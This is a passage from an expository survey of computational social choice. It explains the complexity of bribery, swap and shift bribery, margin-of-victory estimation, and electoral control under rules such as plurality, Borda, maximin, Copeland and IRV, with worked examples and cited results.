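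P needs a weight of at least S to tie. Each unit of weight costs one unit of money, so the budget buys a weight of at most S. P can therefore win only if some group of voters weighs exactly S, and deciding whether such a group exists is the Partition problem.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 3, 5, 5 and 6, which add up to 22. A budget of 11 is enough, because the voters of weight 5 and 6 together weigh 11. If the last number is 8 instead, the total is 24 and P needs 12, but no group weighs exactly 12. A budget of 12 covers a weight of at most 11, so the minimum budget is 13.

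The proof depends on large numbers. When voters have both weights and prices, there is still a fast algorithm if either the weights or the prices are small. For example, if 100 voters each ask for at most 1,000 units, no group costs more than 100,000, and the algorithm can keep a table of the greatest total weight that can be bought with each sum of money. Faliszewski and colleagues note that voters set their own prices and may well set them low, so an NP-complete problem can still be easy in the elections where people would want to bribe voters.

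### When nobody may be paid to vote for the favourite

In negative bribery, where the briber may move votes only between other candidates, P's score cannot rise. Every rival above P must lose its excess votes, and the rivals below P need enough room to take them without overtaking P. If voters differ only in price, this is possible exactly when the total excess is no larger than the total room, or equivalently when P has at least the average score, n/m. The average in the 100-ballot election is 33⅓, so B can win this way with 40 votes, but C, with 10, cannot, whatever the briber spends. When P can win, the budget is the total price of moving the excess votes from each rival above P, choosing that rival's cheapest supporters.

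Weights alone make negative bribery NP-complete, even if the briber may bribe every voter. Suppose P has one voter of weight S, A has voters whose weights form a Partition list with sum 2S, and B has no voters. Since P cannot gain votes, the briber must move voters with total weight exactly S from A to B. Ordinary bribery avoids this difficulty because the briber can move votes to P, and extra votes never hurt P.

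Weights can also force a briber to involve a candidate who was no threat. In another example from Faliszewski and colleagues, the leader has a voter of weight 10 and a voter of weight 2, P has 10, a third candidate has ten voters of weight 1, and two others have 9 each. The briber may bribe three voters. Moving the leader's voter of weight 2 to either candidate with 9 would give that candidate 11, more than P has. The only solution is to move that voter to the third candidate and move one of the third candidate's voters to each of the candidates with 9, which leaves all five candidates with 10.

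### Approval voting

Changing one approval ballot can take marks from several rivals at once, which makes the number of changed ballots hard to minimise even when all voters are alike. Suppose P is 101 marks behind each of 300 rivals, no ballot approves more than three of these rivals, and the briber may change 100 ballots. P can gain at most 100 marks, so every rival must lose at least one. The 100 ballots give the rivals at most 300 marks in total, so the briber must find 100 ballots that together approve each rival exactly once.

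This is *exact cover by 3-sets*, another NP-complete problem, and Faliszewski and colleagues show how to turn any instance of it into an approval election of this kind. Choosing the voters is the only hard part. If the group is given in advance, as in coalitional manipulation, its members approve only P.

When a briber pays for each mark separately, the fast method tries each final score P might have. For each score, it buys the cheapest marks that bring P to that score, then the cheapest removals from each rival who is still ahead. The method stays fast when voters also have weights, if either the weights or the prices are small. If both can be large, the problem is NP-complete again, by a reduction from Partition.

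### Which scoring rules are easy?

A positional scoring rule gives α₁ points for first place, α₂ for second and so on down to αₘ. Faliszewski and colleagues prove a *dichotomy* for these rules when the number of candidates is fixed: each problem is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete, depending on a simple condition on the points.

| Voters | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
|---|---|---|
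| Equal weights, with or without prices | Every scoring rule | None |
| Different weights, equal prices | α₂ = α₃ = … = αₘ | All others |
| Different weights and prices | α₁ = αₘ | All others |

If α₁ = αₘ, all candidates always tie and there is nothing to compute. If only α₂ to αₘ are equal, the rule is plurality with different point values. So once voters have weights, the problem is NP-complete for Borda and veto with just three candidates, but for plurality it is NP-complete only if voters also have prices.

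This is because a bribed plurality voter has only one sensible ballot to cast. Under veto with three candidates, a bribed voter has to rank one of P's two rivals last, and P may need both rivals to collect enough last places. Dividing the voters' weights between the two rivals is again the Partition problem. Prices do not have this effect because, as Faliszewski and colleagues explain, a voter's price no longer matters after the bribe, but a voter's weight still does.

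With an unlimited number of candidates, the problem can be hard even if voters have neither weights nor prices. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2016), in *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules*, settle this for *pure* scoring rules, whose list of points for m + 1 candidates is the list for m candidates with one number inserted. In *k-veto*, each voter vetoes their bottom k candidates and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Apart from the trivial rule under which everyone ties, the smallest number of ballots is quick to compute for these rules and their equivalents:

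- plurality and 2-approval;
- veto, 2-veto and 3-veto, along with versions of 2-veto in which last place costs a candidate more than second-last;
- the rule that gives two points for first place, none for last and one for everything between.

The problem is NP-complete for every other pure scoring rule. These rules include k-approval for every fixed k of at least 3, and Borda, for which Brelsford and colleagues had already proved the problem hard in 2008.

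The boundary at 2-approval comes from the difference between pairs and triples. If each candidate is a point, a 2-approval ballot is a line joining the two candidates it supports. Deciding which ballots to change then means choosing lines so that each point gets a suitable number of them. This is a *matching* problem, and fast algorithms for it have existed for decades. A 3-approval ballot joins three points, and the corresponding problem for triples is NP-complete, as in the approval example.

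For vetoes, the limit for fast computation is one higher, at three per ballot. When all ballots cost the same, the briber should change only those that veto P, because removing a veto from P helps against every rival at once. A 3-veto ballot that vetoes P vetoes only two other candidates, so the problem still involves only pairs of candidates.

Prices can make it worthwhile to buy a ballot that does not veto P. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2023), in *Using Weighted Matching to Solve 2-Approval/Veto Control and Bribery*, give a 2-veto election with a budget of 3, here with the candidates relabelled:

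| Voters | Candidates vetoed | Price of each voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 1 |
| 2 | B and C | 1 |
| 2 | B and P | 1 |
| 4 | C and P | 2 |

A has one veto, B has five, and C and P have six each. The briber can afford at most two of the voters who veto P. Buying only two such voters would leave P with four vetoes and could raise A only to three, so A would still win. But the briber can buy the two voters who veto both B and P, and spend the last unit on a voter who vetoes both B and C. P again has four vetoes, and the three new ballots can bring A and B up to four each, so P ties for first place.

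Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra prove that priced bribery can be solved in polynomial time for 2-veto by reducing it to weighted matching, although it is NP-complete for 3-veto. Bredereck and Talmon had claimed in 2016 that the 2-veto problem was NP-complete, and Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra identify the error in that proof. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor study a rule in which each voter takes one point from their second-last candidate and two from their last. They show that bribery under this rule can be solved in polynomial time, but becomes NP-complete if some voters refuse all bribes.

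### Budgets in swaps

When the briber pays for swaps, the exact budget can be computed quickly for few rules. Plurality and veto are among them because only one position on each ballot matters. For each voter and candidate, it is simple to find the cheapest way to put that candidate first, or last under veto. Elkind and colleagues then treat these costs as prices for whole ballots. They prove that the problem is NP-complete for k-approval with any fixed k of at least 3, even if every swap costs 0, 1 or 2.

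Many other hardness results for swaps come from the *possible-winner problem*, which is to decide whether some voters' partly known rankings can be completed so that P wins. For example, if we know only that a voter prefers X to Y, the full ranking of X, Y and Z could be X > Y > Z, X > Z > Y or Z > X > Y.

Elkind and colleagues turn any possible-winner problem into swap bribery with a budget of zero. They complete each partial ballot in any way that fits the voter's known preferences. Reversing a pair whose order is known costs 1, and reversing any other pair is free. A new ranking costs the sum of the prices of its reversed pairs, so it is free exactly when it agrees with all the known preferences. A candidate can therefore win at no cost if and only if they are a possible winner. So if the possible-winner problem is NP-hard for a voting rule, swap bribery is NP-hard for that rule too.

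Betzler and Dorn (2009), in *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections*, proved the possible-winner problem NP-complete for every non-trivial pure scoring rule except three. It is solvable in polynomial time for plurality and veto, and they left open the rule that gives 2, 1, …, 1, 0 points. Baumeister and Rothe (2011), in *Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy of the Possible Winner*, showed that the problem is NP-complete for that rule too. The full proof spans several papers and, according to *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (2020), uses reductions from several NP-complete problems.

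Under 2-approval and the 2, 1, …, 1, 0 rule, the exact budget is easy to compute when it counts changed ballots but hard when swaps have prices. The hardness reduction uses both free and paid swaps, so it does not apply when all swaps cost the same. The problem can be easy in that case, since Dorn and Schlotter's method quickly computes the minimum number of swaps under k-approval.

Swap bribery can be hard even with a single voter, as Elkind and colleagues prove for k-approval when k may grow with the number of candidates. The briber wants to lift P into the top k, but some candidates above P are expensive to pass and others are free. Rearranging those candidates first may lower the total cost, because P then has to pass only the cheap ones, but finding the best rearrangement is NP-hard.

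Shift bribery removes that option, since the briber may only move P up. Under k-approval, the only change worth buying from a voter is lifting P to place k, so the budget is quick to compute. For Borda, maximin and Copeland, shift bribery is still NP-complete.

Elkind and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes mainly from rankings, more than from the design of particular rules. Their evidence is microbribery, in which the briber reverses one pairwise preference at a time, even if the voter's preferences then form a cycle. With cycles allowed, the minimum is quick to compute for Borda, maximin, and Copeland's rule with ties worth 0 or 1. Requiring each ballot to remain a ranking makes the changes depend on one another, because putting P above a distant rival also means changing the order of each candidate between them relative to P or the rival.

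### The margin of victory, rule by rule

Several hard problems become easy when the goal is only to measure how close the result was, because any change of winner counts. The table gives Xia's results for the margin of victory, with no limit on the number of voters or candidates. It includes three rules not yet mentioned. *Plurality with runoff* holds a head-to-head vote between the two candidates with the most first places. *Bucklin* elects the candidate who is in the top *k* positions on more than half of the ballots for the smallest *k*. *Ranked pairs* goes through the head-to-head results from the most decisive to the closest, accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted, and elects the candidate at the top of the resulting order.

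| Rule | Is the margin at most k? (k may be any number) | Is the margin 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto, Borda and all other positional scoring rules | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Approval | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Plurality with runoff | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Bucklin | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Copeland | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Maximin | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
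| IRV | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Ranked pairs | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For a scoring rule, the current winner D stops being the sole winner as soon as one rival, C, reaches D's score, even if a third candidate overtakes them both. Each altered ballot should put C first and D last, so its effect on the gap between them is a single number. Under Borda with three candidates, altering a ballot that had D first and C last narrows the gap by four points, and altering one that had D directly above C narrows it by three. The algorithm sorts the ballots by this number, changes those with the largest effect first, and repeats the calculation for each possible C.

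Under Borda, computing the constructive budget, the fewest votes that must change to elect a particular candidate, is NP-hard because that candidate has to overtake every rival at once. For a rule with a single winner, the margin equals the lowest constructive budget among the losing candidates. This minimum is easy to find under both Borda and approval voting, although the budget for a particular candidate may be hard to find.

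Plurality with runoff takes more work but has only two stages. The briber can either push D out of the top two or get some rival C into the runoff and have C beat D there. Xia's algorithm tries each C with each possible cap on the other candidates' first-place votes, much as the weighted plurality algorithm tries each r.

Under Copeland and maximin, an altered ballot should still put C at the top and D at the bottom. Choosing which ballots to alter is hard, because a candidate's score depends on many head-to-head contests and one ballot affects them all. In Xia's proof for maximin, K ballots may change and C is the only rival who can catch D. To do so, C must also gain against each of 3K other candidates on at least K − 1 of the K altered ballots. But every ballot worth altering already ranks C above three of these candidates, so altering it gains C nothing against those three. No candidate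 can therefore be in two of these K triples. Choosing the ballots then means finding K triples that cover all 3K candidates exactly once, which is again the exact cover by 3-sets problem.

If the margin is very small, a computer can try every set of ballots. A thousand ballots contain 499,500 pairs, which are easy to check, but about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, which are too many to try.

IRV is hard even when only one ballot may change, because it is no longer clear how to fill that ballot in. It can affect who is eliminated in an early round, and therefore where other people's votes transfer. With 20 candidates, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a single IRV voter who knows the other n − 1 ballots can make C win. Xia converts this problem into one about the margin.

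The construction adds a new candidate, D. Each of the n − 1 known ballots ranks D directly below C, and n further ballots rank D first, so D wins with n of the 2n − 1 first places. Suppose one of D's voters switches to a ballot with D at the bottom. D still has n − 1 first places and reaches the last round, while the other candidates are eliminated in the same order as in the original election with the switching voter as the nth voter. If C is the other finalist, C beats D by n votes to n − 1. If the other finalist is anyone else, at least one ballot that had C first passes to D, and D wins. D therefore loses exactly when the voter could have made C win the original election. Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues have since proved that even a rough estimate of the IRV margin is NP-hard to compute (*Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, 2026).

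Ranked pairs also builds its result step by step. One changed ballot can reverse the order of two close contests, and accepting a different one first may rule out others later. Xia's proof again starts from the problem of whether a single voter can elect C, which is also NP-complete for ranked pairs.

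## What can be computed when the exact budget is out of reach?

Many NP-hard budget problems become manageable when there are few candidates, or when it is enough to approximate the minimum budget or estimate it from a sample of ballots.

### Grouping identical ballots

With m candidates there are m! possible rankings. Most voting rules are *anonymous*, meaning that the winner depends only on how many voters cast each ranking. Six counts therefore describe any election with three candidates. A hundred voters ranking three candidates can produce about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ different lists of ballots but only 96,560,646 different sets of counts, which a computer can go through one by one.

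Elkind and colleagues use this to compute the exact budget for swap bribery, where the briber pays voters to exchange neighbouring candidates on their ballots. Their algorithm goes through every set of counts and, for each one that elects the favoured candidate, finds the cheapest way to reach it from the actual ballots. The price of turning one ballot into another is easy to compute, so the algorithm only has to decide which voter should submit which new ballot. Suppose two voters rank X above Y, and the target is one ballot with X above Y and one with Y above X. If the first voter asks 5 for the swap and the second asks 1, the second should change.

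With many voters, this is a *minimum-cost flow* problem. One unit flows through a network from each old ballot to a new ballot, each link has a price, and each new ballot receives as many units as the target requires. Standard algorithms find the cheapest flow quickly.

The number of sets of counts is at most about n^(m!), which is polynomial in n when m is fixed. But the exponent m! is 6 for three candidates, 24 for four and 120 for five. With 100 voters, adding a fourth candidate raises the number of sets from just under 10⁸ to about 5 × 10²⁴.

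Grouping voters by ballot works only if voters with the same ballot are interchangeable. Voters with different weights aren't interchangeable even when their ballots match, which is why bribery under Borda can be NP-complete with only three candidates.

### Integer programs

Dorn and Schlotter replace the enumeration with an *integer program*, a search for whole numbers that satisfy linear inequalities. Each variable is the number of ballots changed from one ranking to another. The inequalities ensure that the briber changes no more ballots of each kind than exist, stays within the budget, and makes the favoured candidate win.

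The last condition is simple for Borda, because each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the counts. Bucklin needs a separate set of inequalities for each position at which some candidate might first reach a majority, and the algorithm tries these sets in turn. The same method works for Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs. It also works for IRV, with one set of inequalities for each possible order of elimination.

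The program has 30 variables for three candidates, 552 for four and 14,280 for five, however many people vote. Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that integer programs can be solved in polynomial time when the number of variables is fixed. Swap bribery with m candidates can therefore be solved in time f(m) multiplied by a fixed power of the input size, which makes it *fixed-parameter tractable*. Extra voters add little to the running time, but f(m) is enormous, growing like 2^(2^O(m)), where O(m) means at most a constant times m. The method also requires voters with the same ballot to charge the same prices, since the program records only how many of them change.

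In *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time*, Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2018) let prices differ between voters and also reduce the dependence on m. They give each voter a separate block of variables, which record each candidate's position on the new ballot and which pairs of candidates have changed order. Every block has the same internal constraints, for example that no two candidates share a position. Only a few constraints link the blocks. Under Borda, for instance, the favoured candidate's total score across all blocks must be at least as high as each rival's.

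An integer program with this repeating structure is an *n-fold* program. It has more variables when there are more voters, but the time needed to solve it is exponential only in the size of one block. Knop and colleagues obtain these running times:

| Rule | Running time |
|---|---|
| Copeland, Borda and other scoring rules that give at most m points for a place | 2^O(m⁶ log m) · n³ |
| Maximin and Bucklin | 2^O(m⁶ log m) · n⁴ |
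| Kemeny | 2^O((m!)⁶ log m) · n³ |

With five candidates, doubling the number of voters multiplies n^(m!) by more than 10³⁶, but n³ by only 8. The same method computes Dodgson and Young scores, and Knop and colleagues report that it was the first improvement for Young scores since 1977. These bounds don't guarantee a practical algorithm, because m⁶ appears in an exponent and equals 15,625 with five candidates. But they describe the worst case, so many elections may take far less time.

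### Approximating the cost of promotion

When there are many candidates, an algorithm can look for a budget close to the minimum, but for swap bribery even this can be hard. If some swaps are free, deciding whether a budget of zero is enough is as hard as the possible-winner problem. Any multiple of zero is zero, so an approximation algorithm, whatever its factor, would have to determine exactly when zero is enough. Dorn and Schlotter conclude that approximating the budget is NP-hard whenever the possible-winner problem is.

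Shift bribery, in which the briber can only raise the favoured candidate P, is easier to approximate. Under Borda, each place that P rises gains P one point and takes one from the candidate P passes. Passing a rival L therefore cuts L's lead over P by two points, and passing anyone else cuts it by one. A briber who ignores whom P passes needs at most twice as many places as one who takes this into account. But if prices rise steeply, doubling the number of places can much more than double the cost, so the approximation algorithm buys them in two rounds.

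Suppose the cheapest successful plan raises P by K places in total. In the first round, the algorithm buys the K cheapest places it can, on any ballots. These cost no more than the plan, which also buys K places. Let r be the number of the plan's places still missing. In the second round, the algorithm buys the r cheapest further places. These cost no more than the r missing places, and so no more than the whole plan. The two rounds together therefore cost at most twice the minimum.

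This is enough for P to win. The r missing places would have cut any rival's lead by at most 2r points. P instead gains r places from the first round that were not in the plan and r more from the second, and each of these 2r places cuts every rival's lead by at least one point. Since K and r are not known in advance, the algorithm tries every pair of values and keeps the cheapest result that elects P.

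The factor of 2 can make a difference. Suppose L leads P by ten points, each place P moves up costs 1, and no other rival matters. Passing L on five ballots might be enough, but an algorithm that ignores whom P passes could spend 10 instead of 5.

Elkind and colleagues proved the factor-2 guarantee for Borda, and Elkind and Faliszewski extended it to all positional scoring rules in *Approximation Algorithms for Campaign Management* (2010). Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat then found a *polynomial-time approximation scheme* for these rules in *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* (2019). For any ε above 0, such a scheme finds a budget at most 1 + ε times the minimum, in time that is polynomial for each fixed ε but may grow very quickly as ε shrinks. The factor-2 algorithm is easier to adapt, and researchers have used it for campaigns in which one purchase moves P on several ballots.

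A similar scheme by Keller and colleagues approximates the number of changed ballots under Borda and k-approval. When Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat wrote their paper, nobody knew whether such a scheme existed for every scoring rule.

Rules based on head-to-head contests are harder to approximate. Under maximin, P may need extra votes against many rivals, and raising P on one ballot can gain a vote against several of them. The best guarantee in *Approximation Algorithms for Campaign Management* is a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and the paper also shows that no fast algorithm can have a factor that grows more slowly. The method relies on a link with Dodgson's rule, under which a candidate's score is the cost of the cheapest shift bribery that makes them a Condorcet winner when every place costs 1. For Copeland, *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery*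 reports "severe limitations" on what any fast algorithm can guarantee.

### How prices and social ties matter

An algorithm for shift bribery can also exploit a plan that is small in some other way. *Shift Bribery over Social Networks* (Hota, Bandopadhyay and Dey, 2026) summarises results by Bredereck and colleagues, who found that the problem's difficulty depends on which quantity is small and how prices are set. When the parameter is the total number of places P rises, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable under some voting rules. When the parameter is the number of voters the briber approaches, the problem is *W[2]-hard* for Borda, maximin and Copeland, which is strong evidence that it is not fixed-parameter tractable.

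This is why a small budget makes the search much easier when every place has a price than when a flat price moves P any distance on a ballot. If every place costs at least 1, a budget of 5 buys at most five places. If the flat price is 1, the same budget buys changes to at most five ballots, but P can rise by hundreds of places.

Hota and colleagues also model voters who influence one another, so that raising P on one voter's ballot also raises P on the ballots of the people that voter influences. This influence makes the problem NP-complete even if every bribe costs 1, whereas without it a two-candidate election is easy because the briber can buy the cheapest votes.

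Their proof uses the *dominating set* problem, which is to choose k people in a network so that everyone else knows at least one of them. They take n voters in a network and n − 1 voters with no ties to anyone. All 2n − 1 voters oppose P, who needs n votes to win, and k bribes are enough exactly when the network has a dominating set of size k. Finding the fewest bribes is easy for some networks. For example, if everybody fully influences everybody else, one bribe wins all the votes.

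### Estimating the maximin margin from two scores

The exact margin of victory under maximin is NP-hard to compute, but Xia showed that two scores are enough to estimate it within a factor of 2. Let S(c) be the number of votes candidate c gets in their worst head-to-head contest. Let W be the winner, R the runner-up and g the gap S(W) − S(R). If M is the margin of victory, then

g/2 ≤ M ≤ g.

The lower bound holds because changing one ballot alters each head-to-head result by at most one vote. Each change can therefore lower S(W) by at most one and raise S(R) by at most one, which narrows the gap by at most two, so closing a gap of g takes at least g/2 changed ballots.

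For the upper bound, let X be W's opponent in W's worst contest. The briber replaces a ballot that ranks W above X with one that ranks R first and W last. W loses a vote against X, so S(W) falls by one, and S(R) cannot fall. After g such changes, R has caught up. The briber cannot run out of suitable ballots before then, because S(W) would be zero once no ballot ranked W above X, and S(R) is never below zero. If a fixed order breaks ties, the briber may need to change one more ballot.

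In the 29-voter election used earlier to compare Dodgson's and Young's rules, A gets 13 votes in its worst contest and B gets 11. The gap is 2, so the margin is 1 or 2. It is 1, because changing a single ballot from D > B > A > C to B > C > D > A takes a vote from A against C and gives B another vote against D, which leaves A and B tied at 12. An algorithm that always returned g would give 2, twice the true margin.

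The hard part of the exact problem is choosing the best collection of ballots. The two scores avoid this choice by giving only a range for the answer.

For Copeland, Xia uses a similar lower bound. Let Γ be the number of changed ballots that would be enough to alter the outcome if each one could shift every useful head-to-head contest by a full vote. The true margin is at least Γ, because a real ballot can't shift the contests by more than that. It is at most 2(⌈log m⌉ + 1)Γ, where m is the number of candidates and the brackets mean rounding up, so the range widens as m grows.

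### Sampling the ballots

All these methods need the full list of ballots. A pollster does not have it, and an auditor may want to read as few ballots as possible. Dey and Narahari (2018), in *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling*, therefore ask how many randomly chosen ballots are enough for an estimate. Their definition has three parameters. An estimator solves the (c, ε, δ) problem if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its answer differs from the true margin M by at most

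cM + εn.

The first term allows an error in proportion to the margin, and the second allows an error in proportion to the number of voters.

For k-approval, c can be 0. The estimator draws ballots at random, returning each one before drawing the next, and scales up the results to estimate every candidate's score. It then halves the gap between the top two, as in the plurality example with 100 ballots. Dey and Narahari prove that the sample needs at most

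(12/ε²) ln(2k/δ)

ballots. With ℓ ballots in the sample, the chance of misjudging the score of a candidate with s points by more than εn/2 is at most 2 exp(−ε²ℓn/(12s)). This chance is smaller for candidates with fewer points. Because the scores add up to kn, the total chance of any such error is at most 2k exp(−ε²ℓ/12), however many candidates there are. Setting this equal to δ gives the formula.

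By the formula, 3,595 sampled ballots are enough to estimate a plurality margin to within 10% of n with 90% confidence, and 6,358 are enough for 99%. Dey and Narahari quote 3,600 ballots for 99% confidence, but their formula gives about that number for 90%. The sample sizes are the same for a thousand voters as for a hundred million.

But with a million voters, an error of 10% is 100,000 ballots. If the true margin is 500, this estimate shows only that the race was fairly close. Reducing the error to 500 ballots would take about 254 million draws at 99% confidence, so counting every ballot would be far quicker. A better estimator would not help, because Dey and Narahari prove that the necessary sample also grows in proportion to 1/ε². Even with two candidates, it takes that many ballots to distinguish an exact tie from a slight lead.

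Under maximin, the estimator calculates head-to-head results from the sample and returns two-thirds of the gap g. Since M is between g/2 and g, as derived above, two-thirds of the true gap is off by at most a third of M: too high by that amount when M is g/2, and too low by that amount when M is g. So c is 1/3, and the rest of the error comes from sampling. With (24/ε²) ln(2m/δ) ballots, the sampling error is at most εn with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten candidates, an ε of 0.1 and 99% confidence, this is about 18,200 ballots.

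This is compatible with the NP-hardness of computing the exact margin. The hard problem is to decide whether, say, 40 changed ballots are enough or 41 are needed. In an election with a million voters, an allowance of even 1% of n is 10,000 ballots, so the estimator does not need that precision. It only needs a quantity that is easy to compute and stays close to the margin. For Copeland the best such quantity is Γ, which can be far from the margin when there are many candidates. The permitted value of c then approaches 1, which means the error can be nearly as large as the margin and the estimate is of little use.

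### The IRV margin

No such quantity is known for IRV with many candidates, and a good one is unlikely because Hillebrand and colleagues proved in August 2026 that approximating the IRV margin within a factor of n^(1−ζ) is NP-hard for any constant ζ above 0. This is almost the worst result possible, since an algorithm that always answers n is within a factor of n. Earlier work had proved hardness only for a factor of 2.

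The proof starts from *3SAT*, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. A clause is a condition such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Hillebrand and colleagues turn the formula into an IRV election between two main candidates, W and A, and many minor ones.

In the early rounds, the election eliminates one of two minor candidates for each variable. One stands for "true" and the other for "false", and the survivor gives the variable's value. These contests are so close that a single ballot can decide all of them. Each clause has t voters, who rank first the three minor candidates that would satisfy the clause, and then W. Their votes transfer to W if all three are eliminated, and otherwise stay with a minor candidate.

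When the minor candidates hold all the clause votes, W leads A by one vote. If the formula can be satisfied, the briber needs to change only one ballot, taken from a supporter of W. The changed ballot settles the early rounds so that every clause is satisfied, then transfers to A, who wins by one vote. If the formula cannot be satisfied, some clause always fails and W gains at least t votes, so the briber must change at least t/2 ballots to change the winner. An algorithm that could distinguish a margin of 1 from a margin of t/2 would therefore solve 3SAT, and t can be made as large as the proof requires.

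By the theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm always approximates the IRV margin within a factor of 2, 100 or even √n unless P = NP. The same is true of the budget for electing a named candidate. However, the elections in the proof are very unlike real ones. With ζ = 1/2 and a formula of only ten variables, the construction has 42 candidates and more than 10¹⁷ ballots. Exact search still succeeds on many real elections.

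The theorem also requires the number of candidates, m, to grow. It can grow slowly, since the result holds even when m is at most n^ζ. For a fixed number of candidates, the integer programs described above still find the exact margin in polynomial time. The theorem does not rule out estimating the margin to within εn. When n is large, margins of 1 and n^(1−ζ) are both tiny fractions of n, so such an estimator would not have to distinguish them.

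An upper bound on the IRV margin is also easy to find. Any order of elimination that ends with a different winner gives one. In each round, the candidate due to be eliminated has some number of first places more than the candidate with the fewest. Hillebrand and colleagues prove that the margin is at most the sum of these differences plus m². The bound may be far too high, because the best of the m! orders can be hard to find.

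The m² term covers the ballots needed to break ties in the right direction, and it cannot be dropped. Hillebrand and colleagues construct elections in which the candidate due to be eliminated is tied for last place in every round, so all the differences are zero, yet changing the winner takes at least (m − 3)²/64 ballots. With 83 candidates, that is at least 100 ballots.

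## What if voters or candidates are added or removed instead?

In control problems, the organiser changes who votes or who stands, and the budget is the number of voters or candidates added or removed. The organiser knows how everybody would vote, as in bribery problems. Papers on control usually follow the unique-winner convention, so a tie for first place is enough to unseat a winner.

### Adding and deleting voters

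When the organiser can add voters, the budget is the smallest number of unregistered people, drawn from a given pool, whose votes would bring about the wanted result. When the organiser can delete voters, it is the smallest number of registered voters who would have to stay away. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* gives vans that take supporters to the polls as an example of adding. In *Anyone but Him*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005) give the example of a lecturer who deletes voters by handing out course evaluations on a day when some of the unhappy students are absent.

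Under plurality, both budgets are quick to compute. To unseat the winner by deletion, the organiser removes as many of the winner's voters as the winner's margin over the runner-up. Addition takes slightly more care because the pool may contain too few of the runner-up's supporters. The organiser checks the rivals from the closest to the furthest behind and stops at the first one with enough supporters in the pool to close the gap. This finds the minimum because a vote added for one rival doesn't help another, so splitting the additions between rivals would waste some of them.

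In the plurality election where A has 50 votes, B has 40 and C has 10, suppose the pool of voters who can be added contains 8 supporters of B and 50 of C. B needs 10 more votes to tie with A but can gain only 8, so the budget is the 40 added votes that C needs to tie.

### How the three counts compare

Changing a ballot has the same effect as deleting it and adding a new one. It might seem that additions or deletions alone should always cost about twice as much as changes. In the 100-ballot election, with an unlimited pool, this is true for B but not for C:

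| Result | Ballots changed | Voters added | Voters deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ties for first | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| B wins outright | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| C ties for first | 24 | 40 | 70 |
| C wins outright | 24 | 41 | 72 |

Adding a vote for C cuts both rivals' leads by one. Switching a vote from a rival to C cuts that rival's lead by two and the other's by one. Deleting a vote for a rival cuts only that rival's lead, so C needs separate deletions to overcome A's 40-vote lead and B's 30-vote lead.

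The same reasoning gives limits for every plurality election. Let b, a and d be the fewest changes, additions and deletions that bring a candidate level with the leader, when the pool has enough supporters. With m candidates,

b ≤ a ≤ 2b and b ≤ d ≤ mb.

Changing votes never takes more ballots than adding or deleting them, because moving a vote from a leading rival to the favoured candidate does at least as much as adding a vote for that candidate or deleting one for the rival. Two additions can replace any one change. With m candidates, deletion can take up to m times as many ballots as changing votes, because a changed ballot narrows the gaps to all m − 1 rivals by one vote and the gap to one of them by a second vote, while a deleted ballot narrows only one gap by one vote.

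These limits depend on the voting rule. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010), in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, describe a rule that numbers the candidates from 0 to m − 1, divides the number of voters by m, and elects the candidate whose number is the remainder. Adding or removing one voter changes the winner, but changing ballots never does, because the number of voters stays the same. Nobody would use this rule, but it shows that adding one voter can change an outcome even when changing any number of ballots cannot.

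### When extra supporters cause a defeat

Under plurality it is at least obvious which voters to recruit. Under IRV it may not be. Suppose 21 people vote as follows:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | B | C |
| 8 | B | A | C |
| 6 | C | A | B |

Suppose that in an instant-runoff election A has 7 first places, B has 8 and C has 6. C is eliminated, C's votes pass to A, and A beats B by 13 votes to 8. If two more people vote, both ranking C first, A second and B last, C has 8 first places and A is eliminated instead. A's votes pass to B, who beats C by 15 to 8. Adding two voters who prefer A to B has changed the winner from A to B.

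Added supporters can hurt a candidate in this way only if they rank someone else first. If the two newcomers had ranked A first, A would have had more votes in every round and the other totals would have stayed the same, so C would still have been eliminated and A would still have won.

An organiser who wants B to win outright would need to add six voters who rank B first, but adding two who rank B last is enough for B to win. Moving B up on existing ballots can also make B lose. In the election with 23 voters, which B wins, suppose two of C's voters move B to the top of their ballots. B now has 10 first places, A has 7 and C has 6. C is eliminated, C's remaining votes pass to A, and B loses by 10 votes to 13. B loses because C no longer has enough votes to outlast A.

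### Adding and deleting candidates

Adding a candidate can split a rival's vote. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* gives the example of the 2000 American presidential election. If Ralph Nader had not been running, someone who wanted George W. Bush to win might have added him to draw votes from Al Gore. Deleting a candidate can reunite a split vote. In the 100-ballot plurality election, if C's ten supporters all prefer B to A, removing C leaves A and B tied at 50. Changing five ballots from A to B would also produce a tie, though deleting a candidate and changing a ballot are hardly equivalent.

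Much of the early work compares plurality with the *Condorcet rule*, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise elects nobody. Under the Condorcet rule, the budget for electing P by deleting candidates is the number of rivals whom P does not beat head to head. In the 29-voter election used earlier to compare Dodgson's and Young's rules, this budget is three for A and one for each of the others. A therefore needs the most deletions to win, although A needed the fewest replaced ballots.

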